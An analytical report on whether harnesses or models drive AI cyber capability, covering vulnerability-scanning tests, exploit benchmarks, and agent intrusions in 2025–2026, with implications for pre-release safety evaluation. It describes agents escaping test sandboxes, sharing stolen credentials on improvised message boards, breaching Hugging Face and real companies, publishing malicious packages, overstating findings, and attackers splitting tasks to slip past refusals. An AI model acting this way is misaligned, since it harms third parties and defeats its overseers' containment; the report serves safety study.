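For the FreeBSD test, Fort extracted the single function that contained the flaw and added a note about what the function did and which of its inputs came from the network. Fort gave this to eight models in one request each, with no tools, and all eight found the flaw. The smallest was OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b, which cost $0.11 per million tokens and uses only 3.6 billion parameters (values learned in training) to process each token.

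The OpenBSD flaw was subtler, and the models did much worse even with a hint about the kind of arithmetic error to consider. GPT-OSS-120b, which uses 5.1 billion parameters at a time, worked out the whole flaw and proposed essentially the right repair. Kimi K2 worked out part of it. Fort graded the other six from B+ to F. The F went to Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but declared the OpenBSD code robust.

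A reader then pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability in the FreeBSD function after the repair. Fort gave the repaired version to six of the models three times each, and 12 of the 18 answers were false alarms. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right all three times. This considerably weakens the eight-out-of-eight result, because a user can't learn which version needs repair from a model that reports a flaw in both.

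The main objection to the test was that choosing the function for the models had removed most of the search. FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system, has about 35,000 files. Fort conceded that the scores were an upper bound on what the models would achieve alone, but argued that a good harness would narrow the search in much the same way.

Building an attack also takes much more than recognising a flaw. When Fort described which of FreeBSD's defences were missing, the models suggested sensible ways to exploit the flaw. None proposed the method Mythos had used to deliver an attack too large for one message. Several proposed other methods, but nobody tested them.

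### Scanning a whole operating system

In *System Over Model*, Fort tried to answer the objection about the search with a scanner of about 1,700 lines of code. For each file, a cheap model writes a briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters it. The scanner then prompts a model separately to look for flaws, and puts each finding through several rounds of review in which a model tries to reject it. The reviewing model can search the rest of the project for text, but the scanner never runs the code. No model chooses what to do next, so the scanner barely counts as an agent harness by Macedo's definition.

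Fort first gave the scanner the whole 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw, in versions from before and after the repair. Three models were used in both this test and the one on the isolated function.

| Model | Found the flaw, function alone | Found the flaw, scanner on whole file | No false alarm after repair, function alone | No false alarm after repair, scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
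| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The scanner missed the flaw more often, but it let GPT-OSS-20b tell the two versions apart, which is the kind of improvement AISLE attributes to the system. But three runs per model is very few, and the false-alarm columns count only alarms about this flaw, not any others the scanner raised in the same file.

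Fort then ran the scanner on FreeBSD's entire kernel, 7.5 million lines, using OpenAI's smallest GPT-5.4 model. After ten hours, hundreds of findings had survived the automatic review. AISLE examined the 30 or 40 with the highest confidence scores, with the help of coding assistants. Several were real bugs, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one of them. Another, a memory error about 26 years old, was still under investigation when Fort published. Model fees came to less than $100 for this scan, a similar scan of OpenBSD and all the tests combined.

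This largely answers the complaint that someone had to point the model at the right function, but it doesn't show that a small model can do the whole job. The small model made many mistakes in its own review, so people and coding assistants had to sort the results, and the $100 figure excludes their time. The scanner's prompts were tuned for memory errors, and the scanner reliably detected only a handful of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE had found earlier with its full system. Fort reports new candidate flaws in OpenBSD but doesn't report rediscovering the 27-year-old flaw.

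### Finding candidates

AISLE and Anthropic were partly arguing about different tasks. Finding suspicious code, confirming that it has a real flaw, and building an attack require different abilities, and the evidence about the harness differs for each.

A harness can make a large difference to the search for vulnerabilities. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, received the whole OpenBSD file and little more than an instruction to find the vulnerability. None found it in eight runs each. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Opus 4.6 found the same flaw in all three runs. Vidoc used the open-source harness OpenCode and had the model divide each file into sections, with a separate agent examining each section. The prompts also differed in other ways, but dividing up the file is a plausible reason for the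 large gap.

Vidoc's results also show the limits of the harness. With the same method, GPT-5.4 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and one in Botan, a cryptography library, in every run. Neither fully reproduced Anthropic's findings in the video software FFmpeg or in wolfSSL, another cryptography library. The closest wolfSSL run found a missing check in the right place but got its purpose wrong.

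Vidoc started from files it knew contained flaws, and each file cost up to $30 to scan. At that price, scanning FreeBSD's whole kernel would cost about $1 million, so a harness needs a cheaper way to decide where to look. Anthropic used a ranking, and AISLE used a model cheap enough to read everything.

Later comparisons don't give Mythos a clear lead at finding flaws. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested a type of web flaw that lets one user reach another's data. Mythos ranked 15th of 17 set-ups by the share of known flaws found, and an open-weight model beat it for $4.29 a run. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because Mythos ran in a product that looks for many types of flaw and Semgrep graded its answers differently. In Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home*, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did better than a leading coding agent on the same type of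 flaw, using only a simple harness and some advice on where to look. Semgrep reports a big gap between such plain set-ups and custom harnesses. Semgrep and Vidoc sell security tools, so they have the same reason as AISLE to stress what surrounds the model.

Adding more software around a model doesn't always help, though. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using models to find logic bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. A logic bug is a flaw in code that runs normally but doesn't enforce its own rules, such as a login check that someone can bypass.

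Counts of discoveries can't settle the dispute. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that 21 organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious vulnerabilities in May 2026 than their 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Fort cites a Berkeley tracker on which AISLE leads Anthropic in four of eight categories, including the total number of previously unknown flaws found. That count also depends on each company's staff, time and choice of targets, not only on its models.

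### Confirming that a flaw is real

A harness that can run the program can easily check a suspected memory error, because standard tools report forbidden uses of memory as the program runs. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found with such a tool, and all 112 were real. The harness contributed a great deal to that success, since Opus 4.6 was an older and weaker model than Mythos.

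Other flaws have no such alarm, and even a real bug may not be a security problem. Both difficulties arose with curl, a program for transferring data that has more than 20 billion installed copies. Its developers had already used AI tools from AISLE, OpenAI and others to find and fix hundreds of bugs. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) reports that someone with access to Mythos then scanned the code for him. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's security team accepted only one, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false positives about behaviour described in curl's documentation.

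Stenberg, curl's lead developer, concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it found flaws better than earlier tools. He added that curl was only one project and that Mythos might do better on others. He also praised its descriptions of about 20 other bugs, with hardly any false alarms among them.

Epoch AI took the result as a sign that earlier tools had already found nearly everything Mythos could find in curl. But in October, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* a release that would fix 22 more flaws, one of them significant. Unless most of these were introduced after the May scan, the scan missed flaws that other people and tools later found.

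By then Anthropic was offering free scans to open-source projects with its strongest models. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the results of curl's first scan, in November. The service reported 45 vulnerabilities, and curl's developers accepted five, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the weakness it described. So about 91 per cent of the reports identified real problems, but only 11 per cent identified vulnerabilities. The developers had recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which explains some of the difference. The reports came with code to reproduce the problems, but reproducing a bug doesn't show whether it matters to anyone's security.

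Anthropic's own reviewers were more favourable, agreeing exactly with Mythos's severity rating on 89 per cent of 198 reports. But *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, points out that this figure doesn't measure how often the model flagged sound code before anyone filtered its output.

People still do much of the checking. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months, of which the company's reviewers had checked about 6,000. A better model may reduce this work. Epoch AI thinks that Mythos raises fewer false alarms partly because it can often confirm a flaw by building an attack.

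### Building an attack

The evidence that the model matters is much stronger when the task is to build the attack. Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to turn flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages, into working attacks on that engine, and it succeeded twice. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos, the model produced 181 working attacks. They also gave Mythos a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. It chose 40 that looked usable and built working attacks for more than half of them.

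Anthropic reported these results about its own product, but outside evidence is consistent with them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds attacks, and placed Mythos about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months. It placed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

Newer models have gone further. In April, Mythos could not turn any of the remotely reachable flaws it had found in the Linux kernel into a working attack, even after several thousand scans. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) reports that by October an unreleased model had built a remote attack on Linux that needed no action by the victim. The attack was one of five multi-step attacks on widely used browsers and operating systems. The harness may also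 have improved in those six months, so the change in model may not explain all of the progress.

Fort expected that giving open-weight models real tools would narrow the gap in building attacks. An evaluation of Kimi K3, a newer model than those AISLE tested, offers little support for this so far. The benchmark, ExploitBench, gives models descriptions of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and awards partial credit for each stage of an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent in CAISI's test, ahead of GLM-5.2. But according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, it never reached the final stage, at which the attacker can run any code they like. The best closed models, tested without their usual safeguards, reached that stage on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

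A weaker model can still be useful to an attacker. Even Opus 4.6's two successes may be enough for someone who can retry in private. Skilled people can also supply what the model lacks. Carlini and colleagues note that another company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw with human guidance, whereas Mythos had needed none. Some intrusions also don't require a new attack on a well-defended browser. Kimi K3, for example, completed AISI's 32-step network attack.

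AISLE's argument is therefore stronger for defence than for attack. Fort observes that defenders mostly need to find, confirm and fix flaws, and seldom need a working exploit. Attackers can often skip the search, because a published patch shows them where the flaw was and many systems go unpatched for months. They still have to turn the flaw into a working exploit, which a cheap scanner doesn't do. Open-weight models may soon do more of that work, however, since AISI found that they were only months behind closed models.

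## Intrusions carried out by AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Kimi K3 completed its attack on a simulated network. Agents have also broken into real networks, sometimes for criminals or spies and sometimes during tests that went wrong. These cases show harnesses in use outside benchmarks, although nobody ran them as experiments.

### Extortion and espionage through Claude Code

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

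The harness was Claude Code, an ordinary commercial product. The criminal added a file of standing instructions, which Claude Code supplied to the model in every session. The file presented the work as authorised security testing, described the criminal's preferred methods and explained how to prioritise targets. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, collected credentials and moved through the victims' networks. It also chose which data to steal, read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic concluded that one person with an agent had had the same effect as a whole criminal team.

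*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a more elaborate harness. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had built a program around Claude Code that divided each attack into small technical jobs, gave them to separate Claude agents and combined the results. The program also kept a record of each attack, so work could resume days later without anyone reconstructing what had happened. Most of the tools were standard open-source security software, and the group wrote code mainly to connect them.

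Dividing the work also helped to hide its purpose. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms carrying out defensive tests. Like Meyerson and colleagues' puzzle-solving harness, this one used small steps to make a model reliable, but it also used them to get past the model's refusals.

People chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the choice of which data to take. Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In its example of one break-in, the agents worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. If a four-hour attack needs ten minutes of attention, one operator could in principle supervise 24 such attacks at once.

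The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed that the group had breached "a handful" of them. If that means about five, the success rate was about one in six, which is enough for a group that can attack many targets at once.

Claude slowed the attackers down by inventing results. It often overstated what it had found, reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything it claimed. They could test a password by trying it, but only someone who knew the subject could recognise that a supposedly secret document was already public. Anthropic considers the invented results an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though it doesn't estimate how much time the operators lost.

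Anthropic could see only what the attackers did with Claude, and it inferred the agents' share of the work largely from the speed and volume of requests. That share doesn't measure how much the harness added. An experienced espionage group might have breached some of the same targets without AI, though more slowly.

### The method spreads

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It reports the espionage group's methods among every kind of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anyone can now download an attack framework that reproduces much of what the group had to build.

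One Chinese-speaking group, whose members included two undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations. A lead agent divided the work among many other agents, and the harness saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions. The group broke into an education-technology company and a retailer, and obtained citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. A Russian-speaking espionage operator had agents test whether security software detected the operator's malware. When it did, the agents rebuilt the malware and tested it again. This is the same loop as in the billing repair, with the defender's security software as the verifier.

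Some attackers didn't pay for their tokens. A French-speaking activist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys to AI services, and criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters switched to a victim's keys once they found them. A high token price doesn't deter an attacker who is spending someone else's money, although the owner may notice the bill and cancel the key.

The attackers Anthropic found misusing its models used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus rather than its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, except in one case that involved illicitly copying a model's abilities. This is some of the best evidence from real attacks that a harness can make a model below the top tier useful to a criminal. But Opus models are still capable, and some of the attackers were skilled. Because Anthropic chose the most notable cases to publish, its report also can't show how often people with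 the same tools fail.

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

The most elaborate of these intrusions, which no one ordered, happened in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing models on the ExploitGym challenges without the safeguards its customers get. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but agents got out through the service that supplied their software packages. Some of them then inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material that would help with their tasks.

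According to OpenAI's summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran commands on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and downloaded four private collections of code. Within 13 hours of first running a command there, they had administrator access to several groups of servers. OpenAI says the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to relate to the tests.

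Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from a period of four and a half days, an average of about 160 an hour. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of these actions failed. An employee who worked on the investigation told Forlini that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the cloud provider, they used an option that simulates the command without carrying it out.

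Each failure gave Hugging Face a chance to notice the attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort alerts, connected several signals and flagged the intrusion. But Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face describing the successful path as hidden in the noise of thousands of failed ones. An attacker who makes many attempts is therefore easier to detect but may be harder to understand and stop.

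### Budgets, notes and credentials

OpenAI gave the agents a range of token budgets, some far larger than its products allow, to measure the most the models could do. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe the limits of its environment and join an improvised message board where agents exchanged information. Both were also more likely when the task was difficult. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

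Some of the 198 tasks may be impossible. But the agents rarely gave up, and once the intended route was closed, they spent more and more of their effort on routes OpenAI had not intended. A larger budget can therefore increase risk even when it doesn't make the agent more likely to succeed.

The agents used the message board as persistent memory, which OpenAI's harness did not provide. Some OpenAI models could work in teams through an official tool, but these agents were supposed to work alone. They instead left one another notes in the package service. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

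On 10 July, one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts could make changes on the platform, then posted the credentials for other agents to use. In 2025, Claude's operators had to do that kind of checking themselves. The next day, an agent found a way to read confidential files on Hugging Face's systems, and agents in separate test runs then repeated it, each able to start where another had left off.

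OpenAI found that agents had begun leaving notes for one another in the package service before the test, during training runs in May, and that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. Serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply in one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. So the memory was partly a feature of the software around the agents and partly something the model had learned to build.

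Credentials helped the agents at most stages. In May, agents left notes on the package service using a credential that OpenAI had given to many of them. OpenAI removed the credential from new work in early July, but agents then found another way to leave notes there. Agents also used credentials that users had carelessly exposed on the internet to get into accounts at Hugging Face and elsewhere. According to Forlini, OpenAI confirmed that they had got into four accounts on four public services. They then took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud systems, private network and code from the company's own machines. Finding a password in a public dataset takes little skill, but getting from an ordinary user's account to control of live servers required a model that could find previously unknown flaws.

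Nobody has rerun the incident without the message board, with smaller budgets, or with narrower credentials, so the contribution of each is unknown. The board might have mattered much less if the agents had had no credentials to share on it.

### Incidents in tests at Anthropic and AISI

After OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents among 141,006 runs. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. The four incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with a single agent working for 10 to 34 hours. The agents' task was to break into a fictional organisation's computer and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a mistake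 in the set-up had left them connected.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour, and used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model couldn't reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company, then stopped after identifying the company as real.

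In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. If a loop ends only when the model succeeds, and the model can't report that a task is impossible, a persistent agent has a reason to keep trying other approaches. Anthropic has not yet studied this incident as closely as the others, so it isn't clear how much the inability to abort contributed.

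AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs by seven models on two cyber ranges. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge. It included instructions for using accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed.

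| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents or runs involved | About 700 agents in the attack | Seven runs | 10 of 122 runs |
| How they reached the internet | Through a previously unknown flaw | Through access left open by mistake | Through access granted on purpose |
| Did they share information? | Yes, on a large scale | No | Yes, in a few cases |
| Was the task solvable as set? | Often not, or not by any model so far | Some agents couldn't reach their target | Faulty instructions made some runs seem unsolvable |
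| Who noticed first? | Hugging Face | Anthropic, when it searched old records | AISI's security team, during the tests |

Blocked or apparently impossible tasks appear in all three columns. They can't be the whole explanation, because AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

### Harness, model or containment?

In these incidents, a harness may have amplified a capable model. This explanation fits the OpenAI case best, since hundreds of agents with large budgets and a shared record probably achieved more than separate agents would have. Such attacks also fell more than 100-fold under OpenAI's production harness and instructions, which suggests that the set-up matters a great deal. The explanation fits Anthropic's incidents less well, because those agents worked alone and shared no notes, and the first three incidents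 required only basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. The harness still had to keep each agent running for at least ten hours, but an ordinary loop can do that.

Another possible explanation is that the models were stronger than their developers expected. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that models now have so many capabilities that it is possible to lose track of any one of them. The agents that entered Hugging Face did find previously unknown flaws. However, most of that work came from an unreleased model built for internal research. It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol took the same kind of test and played a much smaller part. When one of its agents got into a Hugging Face worker, it tried and failed to reach further into the system.

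A model's strength also has to be distinguished from its willingness to cause harm. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models took none in 44. These counts somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because most of the actions belonged to one connected effort in which later agents built on what earlier ones had left. Anthropic's simulated version of its Mythos 5 incident gives a better comparison. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models were probably no less able to do the damage, so the difference more likely comes from how they were trained to behave. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the rates may not carry over to real systems.

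In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment, because the agents had been told that everything they could reach was simulated. But in September it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when the record contained signs that it had no authorisation.

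The remaining explanation is that the containment was poor, and there is plenty of evidence for it. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch its agents as they worked, and had not told them what they were allowed to do online. At OpenAI, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, which investigators linked to agents using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the service. The company took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

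The agents reached real systems because they were poorly contained, but this does not explain why they attacked those systems. A sealed test environment would have prevented the harm without changing what the models would attempt. Better isolation would make testing safer, but it would do little about misuse, because most agents in ordinary use need some internet access and criminals have no reason to contain theirs.

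Containment failed in every test incident. The models' behaviour seems to best explain why some agents attacked and others didn't, while the harness, together with what the agents added to it, best explains the scale of the OpenAI intrusion. These are judgements from a few uncontrolled cases. A reckless model could have done little from a sealed computer, and hundreds of copies with live credentials might have done damage even if the model were well behaved.

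The Hugging Face intrusion is weak evidence about moderately reliable models, because an unreleased, highly capable model was mainly responsible for it. GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller role is more informative. One of its agents read protected data using a credential from the message board, and another repeated an attack that the unreleased model had carried out first. A less capable model may be able to use what a stronger one has discovered, much as DeepSeek-V3.1 could use GPT-5.1's notes. But GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the strongest models available, so this doesn't show whether much weaker models could do the same.

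The 2025 campaigns bear more directly on the question. Newer models have overtaken the versions of Claude that the attackers used, and according to AISI's comparison, open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. Anthropic stopped both campaigns from using Claude by banning the accounts, but no developer can ban someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers. In the espionage campaign, though, people still had to choose the targets and discard the credentials that Claude had made up.

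## Judging a model's danger when its harness can improve after release

A safety test before release covers one or a few harnesses with a fixed token budget. A month later, users can give the same model a better harness or a larger budget, and nobody has tested that combination. In 2025, a Chinese espionage group built its attack program with models that Anthropic had already released.

In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. If the developer requires extra safeguards at a success rate of 15 per cent, the model passes the safety test with 2 million tokens but fails it with 50 million. If each doubling of the number of tokens adds the same number of percentage points, as AISI roughly found, the model reaches 15 per cent at a little over 7 million tokens. A user could therefore push a model that passed the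 test over the developer's threshold with less than four times as many tokens as the testers used.

Retries have a similar effect, since four independent attempts, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, are enough to cross the same threshold. A claim that a model is below the threshold means little unless it includes the harness, the budget and the number of attempts.

This mattered less until late 2025. According to AISI, earlier models usually lost track of long tasks and stopped making progress, so a larger budget mostly made the test more expensive.

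### Allowing for later improvement

The most direct remedy is to test with the strongest harness available. But the best harness for one model may work poorly with another, so finding it takes many trials, and a bad choice can lead testers to underestimate the model. When METR tried two popular open-source harnesses in early 2024, both performed noticeably worse than METR's own simplest harness with the same model. Even if testers find the strongest harness available, a better one may appear later.

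Evaluators can also report success as a curve over the budget instead of a single figure. In the example, a curve would have shown the model crossing 15 per cent, and a curve still rising at the end would have shown that the test stopped too soon. AISI wants evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, time and money so that readers can tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a short test. The drawback is that each part of the curve needs repeated long attempts, and evaluators have no established way to predict their results from shorter ones. A curve also describes only one harness, and a better harness could raise the whole curve.

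To allow for improvements that nobody has tested, a developer can add a safety margin, which means treating the model as if it had already scored higher than it did. The right size for the margin is hard to choose. In the example, a margin of 8 points would raise the score from 5 to 13 per cent, and the model would wrongly pass. A margin of 25 points would catch it, but the test would then be useless because every model would fail, even one that scored zero.

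A margin in odds works better at low success rates. Going from 5 to 30 per cent multiplies the odds of success by about eight. If the developer assumes an eightfold improvement in odds for every model, any model that scores above about 2 per cent fails the 15 per cent threshold, while one that can't do the task at all still passes. But distinguishing 2 per cent from zero takes many attempts, and the factor of eight comes from a single illustration.

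The remaining option is to test the model again after release, with the harnesses available then, instead of guessing how harnesses will improve. But someone has to notice that they have improved, and attackers may notice first. Retesting also helps only if the developer can still act on the result.

### Early estimates of the gain

In March 2024, METR tried to find out how large a margin should be. It gave 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a server or answering research questions, to versions of GPT-4, with up to 500,000 tokens per task. In a simple harness, the raw model succeeded 5 per cent of the time, and the version OpenAI had trained to follow instructions succeeded 30 per cent of the time. METR then added better prompts and tools, and a second model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at every step. These additions raised the success rate only from 30 to 38 per cent,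 a difference that could have been due to chance.

METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a competently trained model much more capable through changes outside the model, although it expected substantial room for improvement to remain. The result supports a modest margin, but it is old. METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, whereas the newer agents in AISI's study were still solving new tasks at budgets 20 to 100 times as large. Few of METR's tasks involved dangerous abilities.

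Eli and Joel, two researchers contributing to SaferAI's risk assessments, tried to forecast how fast such gains accumulate by looking for a trend over time in the compute-equivalent gain, a measure Davidson and colleagues had proposed. Their estimates were very rough, and they mainly concluded that the data were too thin and that someone needed to run experiments. They especially wanted to know how well different improvements combine, and how much the improvements help on tasks related to dangerous abilities. Hu and colleagues have since found that the gains from different parts of a harness overlap, at least in programming. The second question is still mostly open outside cyberattacks.

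Evaluators now rely less on forecasts and more on demanding tests. AISI runs attempts with large budgets and publishes the curves, but it doesn't look for the best harness for every model. When it compared open-weight models with closed ones, it made no special effort to adapt its set-up to the open-weight models, and it thinks its results slightly understate what those models can do.

### Models that improve harnesses

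Programmers improve a harness by reading records of failed attempts and changing the prompts, tools or code. This doesn't require retraining the model or having access to its weights. Models can now do much of this work themselves.

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well one model can improve another's harness. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did the tasks and was not changed. It started with a bare harness that only let it run commands and submit an answer. A second model studied DeepSeek's failures on 160 practice tasks and rewrote the harness, repeating this for up to 20 rounds or 48 hours. Huang and colleagues then froze the harness and tested it on 448 new tasks in web research, office work and general assistance.

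| Harness around DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Score on new tasks | Cost of the model doing the rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Bare starting harness | 29.7 | None |
| Rewritten by DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.1 | Under $1 |
| Rewritten by GLM-5.2 | 43.5 | Under $40 |
| Rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.3 | Over $500 |
| Built by people, one for each kind of work | 47.5 | Not stated |

The best automatic harness came within about a point of the human-built ones after at most two days' work. The costs are low, though they don't include running the practice tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, also improved its own harness, which raised its score from 38.0 to 48.4. A user with a downloaded model could therefore improve its harness without help from a closed model.

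These gains probably overstate what a safety test would miss. About four-fifths of GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement came from web research, where it started by building the search and page-reading tools that the bare harness lacked. A competent evaluator would have supplied those tools from the start. On office work, where the bare harness already did fairly well, the gain was only 3.2 points. Huang and colleagues also chose tasks because better harnesses tended to score higher on them, and they ran each experiment only once. When Qwen3.7-Max rewrote the harness for GLM-5.2, the score for general assistance fell from 73.4 to 46.9, even though the overall score rose.

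*HarnessX* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026) reports larger gains, but on weaker evidence. Across 15 pairings of a model with a benchmark, automatic changes to the harness raised success rates by an average of 14.5 percentage points. The largest gain took the small model Qwen3.5-9B from 53 to 97 per cent on simulated household tasks. But the team measured success on the same tasks it had used to improve the harness, and mostly reported the best round. On software repairs, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 45.5 to 63.6 per cent by the third round, then fell to 50.9 by the fifth. In another test, part of an apparent improvement came from a tool that exploited patterns in how the benchmark graded answers.

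An automatically improved harness can score lower on new tasks than on the ones used to improve it. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), an earlier automatic method reached 63 per cent on the software repairs it had practised on but only 54.7 per cent on others. A newer method, which rejected changes that suited only particular tasks, reached 66 per cent and 60.4 per cent respectively. Over all 500 repairs, the newer method raised the score from 51.8 to 61.0 per cent, similar to the gain from a good human-built harness.

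None of these experiments involved attacks. The method requires practice tasks that a program can grade, which exist for hacking but barely exist for laboratory work, so a margin for automatic improvement makes more sense for cyber abilities than for biological ones. Evaluators can use the same method to better estimate the size of that margin. Before release, a developer could have a model improve the test harness and measure how much the score changes, for a few hundred dollars or less in model fees plus the cost of the practice runs.

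### Leaked harnesses and open-weight models

A company's harness code could also leak, giving outsiders whatever the company had learned about getting good work out of a model. This would probably matter less than a leak of the model, because good open-source harnesses already exist and automatic methods can produce others cheaply. A leaked harness also needs a model, and if that model is closed, its developer still receives every request and can refuse to serve the user.

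The developer of an open-weight model has no such chance. AISI points out that monitoring, banning users and withdrawing the model all depend on controlling access to it, and that people with the files can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Once the files are public, the developer permanently loses control over access, while harnesses keep improving. Eli and Joel argued that any assessment of the risk of releasing a model's files, or of having them stolen or leaked, should allow for gains from later harnesses.

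How much this matters depends on how capable open-weight models are. In mid-2026, AISI estimated that they were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber ability, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on AISI's narrow tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. On the 32-step network attack, it got about as far as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI has few cyber ranges, so it considers the second comparison weaker evidence.

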